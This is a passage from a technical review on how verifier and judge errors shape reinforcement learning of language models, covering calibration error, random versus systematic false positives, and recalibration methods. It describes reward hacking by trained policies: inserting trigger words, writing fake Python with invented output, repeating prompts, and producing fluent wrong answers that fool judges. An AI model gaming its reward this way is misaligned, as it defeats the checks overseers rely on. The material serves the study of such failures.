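A also ranked attempts better than B. Its AUC, the probability that a random successful attempt scores above a random failed one, was 0.095 higher. On eight tasks that the researchers examined closely, B often gave low scores to successes and high scores to failures. That alone would weaken the training signal, even if the scores matched success rates on average. Both judges were trained on 20,000 attempts, but A's came from several sources and models, with two successes for every failure. B's came from a single source and a model other than the policies under test, with four failures for every success.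 Either the difference in where the attempts came from or the difference in the ratio of successes to failures could have given B biases that A lacked.

If this run used the paper's stated reinforcement learning objective, which standardizes rewards within each prompt, simple overconfidence could not have caused the collapse either. Standardization would have cancelled any stretch or shift in B's scores on each prompt.

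Another run also fails to isolate the effect of calibration. A policy trained with another poorly calibrated judge solved 21 percent of the tasks in a multilingual coding benchmark, compared with 33 percent for a policy trained with the paper's final judge. But the poorly calibrated judge had learned from about 5,000 attempts instead of 100,000, and it also had a lower AUC.

The experiments are compatible with calibration mattering, but they don't isolate its effect. Training the same policy once with each of two judges from the paper's tests of training data would come much closer to doing so. The two judges were trained on the same amount of data, but with different ratios of successes to failures. Changing the ratio from 2:1 to 1:2 nearly tripled the judge's ECE on one model's attempts, from 0.080 to 0.235, while the AUC fell only from 0.805 to 0.789. Picking the best of 32 attempts succeeded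 62 percent of the time with one judge and 61 percent with the other.

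## Experiments that compare random with systematic judge error

The comparison of two judges for coding agents could not isolate the effect of a judge's errors. To isolate it, other researchers start with a verifier that is right about every answer and add errors on purpose. Some flip verdicts at random, while others add a systematic error, such as passing every answer that contains a certain word. The rest of the training stays the same, so a difference in outcome can be traced to the errors.

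### Why random flips keep the direction

Suppose a verifier passes correct answers with probability TPR (the true positive rate) and wrong answers with probability FPR (the false positive rate), and nothing else about an answer affects its chances. The average reward for an answer is then

FPR + J · Y, where J = TPR − FPR

and Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Like any constant added to the scores, FPR drops out of the expected gradient. This leaves J · E[Y · g], where g is again the direction in which an answer pushes the weights, or J times the gradient from a perfect verifier. A verifier that flips 40 percent of its verdicts has a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, so J is 0.2 and training moves in the right direction with a fifth of the force. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove this for Dr. GRPO. They also show that in ordinary GRPO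 the division by the standard deviation only adds another positive factor.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, follow the effect through a whole training run. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In their simplest model of GRPO, p falls at a rate proportional to

(J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

If J is positive, p keeps falling toward 0, and noise in the verifier affects only the rate of learning. If J is 0, p has no tendency to rise or fall, and if J is negative, p rises toward 1.

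The experiments used about 10,000 Python problems and Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that solved 12.8 percent of the validation problems before training. Each result in the table is the average of five runs.

| J | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
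| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J determined whether accuracy rose or fell, as predicted. But the noisier runs had gained less when training stopped after 1,410 steps. In theory they would eventually catch up, but the runs were too short to test that.

At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to how fast errors die out late in training, but their formulas predict that the verifier without false negatives should do better at that stage, and it did worse. The division by σ is a better explanation. On a prompt where 13 percent of answers are correct, passing 70 percent of the wrong ones gives a pass rate of 74 percent and a σ of 0.44. Rejecting 70 percent of the correct ones gives a pass rate of 4 percent and a σ of 0.19. Dividing by the smaller σ makes the push toward correct answers more than twice as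 strong. In groups of eight, the size used in the experiment, the difference is only about a quarter, because at a 4 percent pass rate most groups contain no pass. On a prompt where most answers are correct, the same arithmetic makes false negatives the more damaging error.

### How much noise a policy tolerates

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO, an older method with a critic, and no KL penalty. For a random 40 percent of the questions, they reversed the verdict on every answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent when all the verdicts were correct. When they reversed the verdicts for half of the questions, which makes J equal to 0, training failed.

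Qwen models may be unusually tolerant of reward errors on this test. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which purely random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Models from other families gained little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that the Qwen model had already been trained on the test problems.

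Llama-3.1-8B tolerated much less noise in Lv and colleagues' experiments. Its accuracy on MATH-500 dropped to 0 when they reversed the verdicts on 30 percent of the questions, although J was 0.4 and Rad and colleagues' model predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak reasoning, and weak models do face a harder problem. If a model gets one answer in ten right and 30 percent of verdicts are reversed, 7 percent of its answers are correct and pass, while 27 percent are wrong and pass. About four out of five rewards go to wrong answers. The average update is still in the right direction, but the noise around it is large.

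It also matters whether errors affect single answers or whole groups. Lv and colleagues argue that flipping verdicts one at a time would hardly affect the final result. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested both kinds of error on programming problems, and according to Gupta and Joshi the single flips did more harm. Flipping every verdict in up to 15 percent of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of a clean run, whereas flipping 10 percent of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO's standardization may explain the difference. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and the verifier flips every verdict, the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing. If it flips only one, that wrong answer gets an advantage of 2.65. Lv and colleagues' method doesn't compare answers within a group, so both findings could be right.

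El Mansouri and colleagues measured larger losses. They trained five small models on school and competition mathematics with a KL penalty, and flipped verdicts independently. The loss ranged from 0.2 points, for Llama-3.2-3B at J = 0.3, to 30.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B at J = 0.1. They prove that under a KL penalty, noise lowers the accuracy at which training settles, because a weaker reward must balance the same penalty. But this effect should be tiny at their β of 0.01. In Dr. GRPO, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(J/β), which is about 22,000 even when J is 0.1. The losses therefore probably come more from slow or unstable training than from this effect. The main experiments also left out clipping, which usually limits how far one step can move the policy. In a short test, restoring a standard limit raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points.

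Lv and colleagues also tried a reward that ignored correctness. It paid 0.025 for each of 40 phrases that suggest careful reasoning, such as "we know that", and subtracted a penalty for repetition. Accuracy peaked at 70.21 percent, not far below the result with correct verdicts, and then declined. The policy had learned to keep revisiting its reasoning until it hit the length limit without giving an answer. The errors of this reward are entirely systematic. It helped while the phrases went with better answers, and did harm once producing more of them kept the policy from finishing.

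### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors in a single setting in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so a program could always compute the right answer. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Each step used four answers to each of 64 new questions. The table gives the trained models' accuracy on 500 further questions.

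| Verifier used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Always right | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common equation format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
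| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind the clean run when the judge rejected half of its correct answers. Both random rows have a J of 0.5, but false negatives hurt OLMo more than false positives did, while false positives were slightly worse for Qwen. False positives therefore aren't always the more harmful error at equal J.

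Systematic false negatives also caused only a delay, because the policy learned to avoid whatever the verifier rejected. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so almost no correct answer passed at first. Qwen then switched to Chinese, and OLMo filled its answers with repetitive English words that the language detector failed to recognize as English. Both went on to learn the arithmetic, so the error affected their writing much more than their accuracy.

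Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, it was passing nearly all wrong answers by about step 50. Accuracy stopped rising because all four answers to a question earned the same reward, which left the policy nothing to learn from. Accuracy plateaued similarly when the verifier rewarded the word "Certainly". The policy opened its answers with the word and then mostly reasoned as before.

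The "python" policies did not simply insert the word either. They wrote something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output. For the sum above, one gave −33.0534 instead of 79.637. Since such answers passed anyway, training reinforced a way of working that almost never gave the right result. (Gupta and Joshi describe this as a fall from 85.6 to 0.6 percent, but the first figure belongs to the run with a perfect verifier. The "python" policy itself fell from 20.6 to 0.6 percent.)

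J does not predict this collapse. A verifier whose only errors are false positives has a TPR of 1, so J cannot be negative, and Rad and colleagues' model predicts no decline. The model assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. Here, a wrong answer passed if and only if it contained "python", so training rewarded the policy for producing that kind of wrong answer.

The pattern of delay, plateau and collapse recurred with other random seeds, with two other training algorithms and in a model with 32 billion parameters. But the pattern depends on what the policy writes at the start of training. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced the word "python" during training, so it learned as if the verifier were perfect. Some triggers are hard to exploit. When the verifier passed any answer whose length fell in a certain range, most runs were only delayed.

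### Which triggers spread

To explain why "Certainly" and "python" had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger. They take the answers that contain it, compute each one's advantage from the true verdicts, and average. For answers to one prompt, this equals

(success rate with the trigger − overall success rate) / σ

with σ now the standard deviation of the true verdicts. If half of all answers are correct but only 40 percent of those with the trigger are, the conditional advantage is −0.1/0.5, or −0.2. Multiplying it by σ and by the trigger's frequency gives the covariance between correctness and the trigger. Its sign therefore shows whether a perfect verifier would encourage or discourage the habit.

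They tested the idea by training 51 policies, each with its own three-word phrase and a verifier that passed any answer containing that phrase. Each phrase had appeared in 5 to 15 percent of OLMo's answers before training.

| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
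| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. With "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating the prompt, which contains those words, instead of solving the problem. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, leaving accuracy close to that of a clean run. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning, even when they were rare, and accuracy then plateaued.

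An answer with the phrase always passes, so the phrase helps as long as answers without it sometimes fail. That advantage shrinks as the policy gets better at arithmetic. A common phrase appears in enough rewarded answers to become dominant early, while a rare one may lose its advantage before it spreads, especially if learning to answer correctly also makes it rarer.

Another experiment fits this account. When "python" earned a pass only 80 percent of the time, Qwen's accuracy first fell and then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50 percent, neither model exploited the word. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but conditional advantage is based on true verdicts and doesn't depend on how often the false pass occurs. A more likely reason is that wrong answers that pass half the time earn an average reward of 0.5, and doing the arithmetic earns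 more than that once the policy gets more than half of its sums right.

### A smaller error that did more harm

The verifier that accepted approximate answers allowed the same margin above and below the right number. Egashira and colleagues then removed half of that interval, so that the verifier accepted errors in only one direction. This made it strictly more accurate, because it rejected some wrong answers it had previously accepted and accepted no new ones. Yet the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo. The one-sided margin probably taught the policy to aim too high or too low, whereas the answers rewarded under the symmetric margin were centred on the truth.

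When a perfect verifier replaced the faulty one for one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required the perfect verifier on every second step. Even then, the policies usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning. Every answer then passed the faulty verifier, so the steps that used it gave the policy no training signal, and the remaining steps trained it on true correctness.

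### Errors that nobody injected

The experiments on decimals are artificial, but Gupta and Joshi find a similar division between random and systematic error across their 58 studies of training on verifiers whose errors arose naturally. A policy trained with a language-model judge that tended to accept generic openings ended up writing "Thought Process:" in 94 percent of its outputs. In another study, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

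Systematic errors that a policy can't easily trigger did less damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies programming tests that miss certain bugs. The same wrong program passes every time, so the error doesn't average out as a random flip would. Gupta and Joshi found that these errors inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the false passes did not become more common over 800 steps. Wrong answer keys taken from a model's own mistakes did more damage, lowering scores by 1.5 points on average when 10 percent of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

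The survey is weaker support than its size suggests because it uses Egashira and colleagues' distinction between random and systematic errors to sort studies that differ in many other ways. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. The error rate also matters. In one study, judges with at most 81 percent accuracy made the policy worse than it was at the start, while judges with at least 92 percent accuracy improved it.

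### What calibration error would have predicted

None of these experiments varied calibration directly, but one can calculate the verifiers' expected calibration error (ECE) by treating a pass as a score of 1 and a fail as a score of 0. Passes contribute the share of all answers that pass but are wrong, and fails contribute the share that fail but are correct, so the ECE equals the share of wrong verdicts.

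A verifier that flips 40 percent of its verdicts at random has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.40, yet training still moves in the right direction. Training can collapse when a verifier errs only on a trigger found in a share f of the answers, which gives it an ECE of at most f. Egashira and colleagues' results for OLMo, which was right 16.2 percent of the time at the start, allow a comparison of both kinds of error on the same task.

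| Verifier's error | ECE at the start | J at the start | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes half of the wrong answers at random | 0.42 | 0.5 | 87% |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 0.08 | 0.5 | 80% |
| Passes answers containing "reason step by" | at most 0.13 | at least 0.85 | 2% |

The verifier that ruined the policy had a higher J and less than a third of the calibration error of the verifier that left it at 87 percent. The one-sided margin also improved calibration but made the outcome worse. It removed false passes without adding any errors, which lowered the ECE on the initial policy's answers.

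Perfect calibration at the start would not have changed these outcomes. The "reason step by" verifier could be calibrated by scoring each pass at the share of passes that are correct, which is at least 0.56, instead of at 1. Fails would stay at 0, because this verifier never rejects a correct answer, and the ECE would be zero. But GRPO's standardization cancels the size of the gap between the two scores, so the policy would receive the same updates and collapse in the same way. The verifier that passes half of the wrong answers at random could also be calibrated, by scoring passes at 0.28, and its policy would still reach 87 percent.

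The ECE of the uncorrected scores would have revealed the danger later in training. When OLMo reached 87 percent accuracy, the verifier that passed half of the wrong answers was wrong about only 6 percent of all answers, so its ECE had fallen from 0.42 to about 0.06. The "reason step by" policy was right 2 percent of the time, and if nearly all its answers contained the phrase, its verifier's ECE had risen from at most 0.13 to almost 1.

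## Calibration on test data and on the policy's own answers

The "reason step by" verifier became worse calibrated without changing, because a calibration error depends on the answers as well as on the judge. For answers drawn from a policy π it is

E_π |E_π[Y | S] − S|

and π matters twice in this formula. It determines how often each score occurs, and which answers lie behind each score.

Developers usually compute the ECE on audit data, a fixed set of labelled answers. Any kind of answer that makes up 0.1 percent of this set adds at most 0.001 to the ECE, however inaccurate the judge's scores for it are. Suppose the judge scores these answers 1 and they are all wrong, while it scores all other answers 0.5 and half of those are correct. The ECE is 0.001. At β = 0.05, the KL-regularized optimum multiplies the odds of the bad answers by exp(10), about 22,000, so they make up 96 percent of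 the policy's answers. On the policy's answers, the judge's ECE is 0.96, and only 2 percent of the answers are correct. A larger audit set helps only slowly, since a random sample of 1,000 answers still has a 37 percent chance of containing none of the bad ones, and a single bad one would look like an ordinary mistake.

### How a change of policy breaks calibration

Let w be the factor by which training changes an answer's probability, π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). If the judge was calibrated on the reference policy's answers, the success rate at score v under the new policy is

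v + Cov(w, Q | S = v) / E[w | S = v]

with both averages taken over the reference policy's answers. The judge stays calibrated if, among answers with the same score, the changes in probability have nothing to do with quality. Selection by score alone meets this condition, and so does a judge whose scores equal true quality. Otherwise, the outcome depends on what the policy learns.

The judge of the 200 answers had an ECE of 0 when half the answers were long. Under a policy that writes only long answers, w is 2 for long answers and 0 for short ones. Answers scored 0.6 are now correct 40 percent of the time, and answers scored 0.4 are correct 10 percent of the time. The ECE rises to 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.24.

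| Share of long answers | Average score | Correct | Score minus success rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.48 | 72% | −0.24 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.51 | 39% | +0.12 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 0.52 | 28% | +0.24 | 0.24 |

The best policy in the table has the same ECE as the worst. A rising ECE shows that the answers have changed, but not whether they are better or worse. The signed gap between average score and success rate is more useful. As training adjusts a weight, this gap changes at the rate E[(S − Y) · g], which is the error in the judge's gradient for that weight. For the length-only policy, the rate is 0.12 at the start, the same as the directional bias B. A gap that widens upward means the judge overrates whatever the policy is learning. If the gap stays constant, the average score and success rate are changing by the same amount, even if the judge is badly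 calibrated throughout.

Measuring the gap requires labels for the policy's current answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warned that overoptimization is hard to detect without labelled data from the regions the policy is exploring.

The correct score for a partial solution also depends on which model will finish it. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) defines the true value of a partial solution as the probability that a particular language model will continue it to a correct answer, and finds that current judges of partial solutions often overestimate this value. The same partial solution might have a value of 0.8 for a strong model and 0.3 for a weak one. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) therefore splits the judge's error into two parts: the difference between the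 score and the value for the model that produced the judge's training data, and the difference between that value and the value for the model now in use. If training makes the policy better at finishing solutions, a judge that was calibrated at the start will begin to score partial solutions too low, even if the set of partial solutions stays the same.

### What a low error on the test data guarantees

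*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a sufficiently accurate judge makes optimization safe, whatever answers the policy learns to give. The paper measures a reward model's error as its average distance from the true reward over the data. It measures harm as regret, which is how far the policy that is optimal under the learned reward falls short of the best possible policy.

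They prove that if the data give every possible action some probability, a low enough error will keep regret below any chosen level above zero. They also prove that for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions on which a reward model with no more than that error still has an optimal policy with high regret. This can happen whenever some bad policy uses only actions whose combined share of the data is smaller than the permitted error, because the reward model can be completely wrong about those actions without exceeding it. Similar failures remain possible with a KL penalty, as in the example above with 0.1 percent bad answers.

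For a judge of single answers the guarantee has a short proof. Let y* be the best answer and ŷ the one the judge scores highest. Then

Q(y*) − Q(ŷ) = [Q(y*) − S(y*)] + [S(y*) − S(ŷ)] + [S(ŷ) − Q(ŷ)]

The middle bracket can't be positive, so the regret is at most the sum of the judge's errors on two answers. If the average error is ε and every answer has a probability of at least d in the data, those two errors add up to at most ε/d. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so d is at most about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. No judge will have an average error small enough to make this bound useful for free text.

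A low calibration error isn't enough to satisfy the theorem's premise, which compares the score with the true quality of each answer. Calibration compares the score with the average quality of all answers that received it. On the 200 answers, the judge's ECE is 0, but its scores differ from true quality by 0.24 on average.

A more practical bound takes into account how far the policy has moved. Let κ be the average of π/π_ref over the new policy's own answers, so that κ is 1 for an unchanged policy and 100 for one that writes only a kind of answer that used to make up 1 percent. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gap between average score and success rate under the new policy is at most

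√κ × √(mean squared error of the scores on the reference policy's answers)

For a calibrated judge, that mean squared error is the grouping loss. The all-long policy has a κ of 2, so the bound is √2 × √0.06, or 0.35, while the actual gap is 0.24. For the flaw in the first section, which grew from 1 to 60 percent of answers, κ is about 36. If the flawed answers are no better than the others and the judge is right about everything else, its root mean squared error at the start is 0.05. The bound and the actual gap are then both 0.30.

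Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that no method of choosing answers can avoid a dependence of this kind. For any method, there are cases in which it falls short of a policy with coefficient κ by at least a quarter of √κ times the root mean squared error. With an error of 0.01 and a κ of 10,000, the shortfall can be 0.25. (This is a shortfall from a better policy, and doesn't mean that quality drops below where it started.)

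For best-of-n without ties, κ is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2, so the developer controls it by choosing n. Reinforcement learning has no such upper limit on κ. Its κ is at least exp(KL), which exceeds 22,000 at a KL divergence of 10.

### Fitting a reward model to answers that will disappear

The same dependence affects how reward models learn, because they are usually trained on comparisons between answers from the starting policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even unlimited data of this kind yield only the best fit to the starting policy's answers. Unless the reward model can represent human preferences exactly, different weights will generally fit a later policy's answers better.

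Their remedy needs no new labels. They multiply the loss on each comparison by the factors w of its two answers, so that the old data count as if the current policy had produced them. Refitting after every update would take too much computation, so they refit only after long stretches of training. The resulting policies did better than those from standard training on summarization and on a chatbot task.

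Developers could reweight an audit in the same way. Counting long answers twice and leaving out short ones changes the ECE on the 200 answers from 0 to 0.24 without new labels. But reweighting works poorly for habits that started out rare. When a flaw has grown from 1 to 60 percent of answers, a comparison between two flawed answers has a weight of 3,600, but only one comparison in 10,000 is of this type, so the result depends on a few labels. If the audit contains no flawed answers, reweighting cannot account for them.

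### A judge that stayed fairly well calibrated

The best evidence for calibrated judges is a November 2026 experiment by Agnihotri and Kapoor, in which such a judge trained a policy about as well as the answer key did. They also measured the judge's calibration on the policy's own answers throughout training. The judge was a model of about 26 billion parameters with an added output layer that gave probabilities for the options "correct" and "incorrect". They asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, which removed position bias. They then adjusted the probabilities with two parameters, fitted on 1,024 labelled answers that four other models had written to mathematics problems, and kept the judge fixed from then on.

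For comparison, the researchers used a second judge built on the same underlying model, with the same prompt, the same averaging over orders and the same two-parameter fit. This judge had not been trained to make such decisions, and they read its verdict from the next-token probabilities. One further run used random rewards, and another used the answer key. The runs were otherwise identical, and in each one the researchers recorded whether each of the 25,600 training answers was actually correct.

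| Reward | ECE on the policy's answers | MATH500 after training | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No training) | | 72.2% | 837 |
| Random | | 72.8% | 863 |
| Comparison judge | 0.141 | 75.5% | 856 |
| Calibrated judge | 0.074 | 76.8% | 1,056 |
| Answer key | | 76.9% | 1,049 |

The two judges were almost equally well calibrated on the answers used for the fit, with ECEs of 0.048 and 0.062, but on the policy's answers one had about twice the error of the other. An audit on the original answers would have missed most of this difference.

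The policy's answers grew longer by about the same amount whether the reward came from the calibrated judge or the answer key, so the policy probably wasn't adding length just to raise the judge's score. The judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the success rate for all 100 steps, so the gap between them didn't grow. By the argument above, the judge had little net directional bias along the training path.

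The comparison judge's average score stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below the success rate. This gap was larger than the other judge's, but it also stayed fairly steady, and the policy trained with the comparison judge also improved. The 1.3-point difference between the two policies was not statistically significant (95 percent interval −0.5 to +3.1). Halfway through training, the policy with the less calibrated judge was 0.9 points ahead. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each condition with only one random seed, and evaluating the same model twice gave scores almost a point apart. They make no claim about which judge trains the better policy.

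Even a clear lead for the better calibrated judge would not have shown that calibration was the cause, because that judge also ranked answers better. It scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 94.3 percent for the other judge. When only one answer in a group of eight was correct, it ranked that answer first 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the other judge. A separate step removed position bias from both judges, so the experiment can't show what a calibrated judge does when such a bias remains. It does show that a judge without access to the correct answers can stay reasonably calibrated through a short training run and produce a large improvement.

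The judge was less well calibrated on the problems that the policy mostly failed, where its scores averaged 0.28 against a success rate of 17 percent. The lower success rate alone would produce some of this gap. About 36 percent of the answers used for the fit were correct. If that share fell to 17 percent while correct and wrong answers each kept the same distribution of scores, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a success rate of 27 percent. By the same reasoning, scores should be too low for a policy that is usually right, and they were too low on the full set of problems. But the judge also separated right from wrong less well on the hard problems (89 percent instead of 95.6), so the success rate can't explain the whole gap.

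During training on these hard problems, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9 to 10 percent. The judge was overconfident, but the policy did not learn to make it more overconfident.

Other subjects were harder for the comparison judge. When Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the fit from mathematics to a test of following instructions, that judge's calibration worsened, with its ECE rising from 0.20 to 0.30. The first judge's ECE fell in all four new subjects but was still 0.14 on code.

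### Judges that policies learned to fool

An experiment from October 2026 had a much worse outcome. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, calibrated each judge's probabilities on the starting policies' own answers, which should work better than using answers from other models. The judges then stayed fixed while the policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on school mathematics problems using GRPO without a KL penalty. For each judge, Wang set a threshold that accepted 80 percent of correct answers at the start, then tracked how many wrong answers scored above it. The table shows some results for the smaller policy, which solved 33 percent of the test problems before training.

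| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Test problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

None of the 12 combinations of judge and policy raised average test accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage. With the answer key as the reward, the larger policy gained 5.4 points. The smaller one gained only 2.2, which could be chance, so the better judges may not be the reason it failed to improve under them. But its accuracy collapsed with the weakest judges and not with the answer key.

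The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with the wrong plan or an arithmetic error. One solution correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. In most runs, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter than those it rejected, so a check for length bias would not have caught the problem.

The policies had moved far by the time this became noticeable. With the smaller policy and a 3-billion-parameter judge, the KL divergence was between 5 and 7.3 when about a third of the wrong answers that could still fool the judge had begun to pass. This puts κ at about 150 or more, so the bound above multiplies the judge's initial error by at least 12. If that initial root mean squared error is 0.1, the bound is greater than 1 and rules out nothing.

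Wang's judges and the one used by Agnihotri and Kapoor had all gone through a two-parameter fit before training, so the fit can't explain why the results were so different. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was much larger and ranked answers better, and they also used a small KL penalty and a shorter run. Any of these may have mattered. Within Wang's experiment, judges that ranked answers better at the start tended to be harder to fool (the rank correlation between ranking skill and the policy's success at fooling the judge was −0.69).

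Wang also compared eight measurements that might predict this before training. On the first eight combinations, the best predictor was the slope of the calibration curve, which measures how steeply the success rate rises with the judge's raw score. That advantage didn't hold on three new judges, where the slope ordered two of the three pairs correctly and ranking skill ordered all three correctly, but three judges are too few to decide between the measures.

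### Scores on a fixed test set

When developers measure agreement with a reference judge on a fixed set of answers, it has the same weakness as calibration. Liu and colleagues tested their judges on 738 examples from the same collection as the judges' training data. The answers came from a pool of existing models, so they could not show habits that the policies learned later.

Two of their judges with 4 billion parameters reasoned before giving a mark, and differed by less than one point in agreement with the gold standard, on a scale where 100 is perfect. One had learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning before practising on its marks, while the other had only practised on the marks. Policies trained with the second judge showed the familiar pattern of high rewards and poor gold scores. A policy trained with the first reached very high gold scores, but it did so by using the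 invented refusals described in the first section. Its gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. The policy also won about 90 percent of its comparisons on a creative writing benchmark judged by a different model, GPT-4.1. The static test used the gold standard's marks as the truth, so it could not have revealed a weakness that the gold standard shared.

*R-Align* (2026) reports a similar divergence between two judges that scored similarly on three standard benchmarks. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each judge, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. One policy kept improving on outside tests of science, code and instruction following, while the other's performance collapsed.

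A judge can also lose its resolution on the policy's answers. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge was very accurate on a fixed set of answers. After 800 training steps, however, it gave nearly the same reward to every answer within each of the eight groups of four that the researchers examined. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge still distinguished between answers within a group, and an outside evaluator rated the policy trained with it the best in the comparison.

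## What recalibrating a judge changes and what it leaves

A developer who finds a high ECE can lower it without retraining the judge. To recalibrate, the developer compares the judge's scores on a set of labelled answers with how often those answers are correct, then fits a function that turns each old score into a new one. The function's only input is the score, so a long answer and a short one that both scored 0.6 get the same new score. The grouping loss therefore stays the same, or rises if the function merges scores that used to differ.

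### Three ways to fit the function

Platt scaling fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on the scores. A raw score s becomes σ(a·s + b), where a and b minimize log loss on the labelled answers. With only two parameters, the method needs few labels, but it fits badly if the true relationship doesn't follow the logistic function's S-shape.

Temperature scaling has a single parameter, T. It replaces the judge's probability p with σ(z/T), where z = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the logit of p. A T above 1 moves every probability toward 0.5. For example, a judge that always reports 0.9 and is right 67 percent of the time needs a T of about 3.1. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, z is the gap between two rewards, so temperature scaling divides every reward by T.

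Isotonic regression assumes only that the success rate never falls as the score rises. Among all functions with this property, it picks the one closest to the outcomes in squared error. Suppose five labelled answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and their outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The usual algorithm starts with the outcomes and averages neighbours wherever a higher score has a lower value. Here it averages the second and third, giving 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The result is a step function, and *Know What You Don't Know* notes that the average prediction on each step equals the observed success rate. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes isotonic regression as more powerful but more prone to overfitting. In this example, it overfits by giving any answer that scores 0.7 or more a probability of 1 based on only two labels.

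All three methods need answers that the judge didn't train on. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) points out that if a model separates its own training examples perfectly, isotonic regression on those examples returns only zeros and ones.

### Rankings, ties and the KL penalty

The three functions never put a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one, except that Platt scaling reverses every ranking when a is negative, which happens if a judge's scores run opposite to quality. Except in that case, best-of-n returns the same answer before and after Platt or temperature scaling because it uses only the order of the scores, and any directional bias that influenced the choice still influences it.

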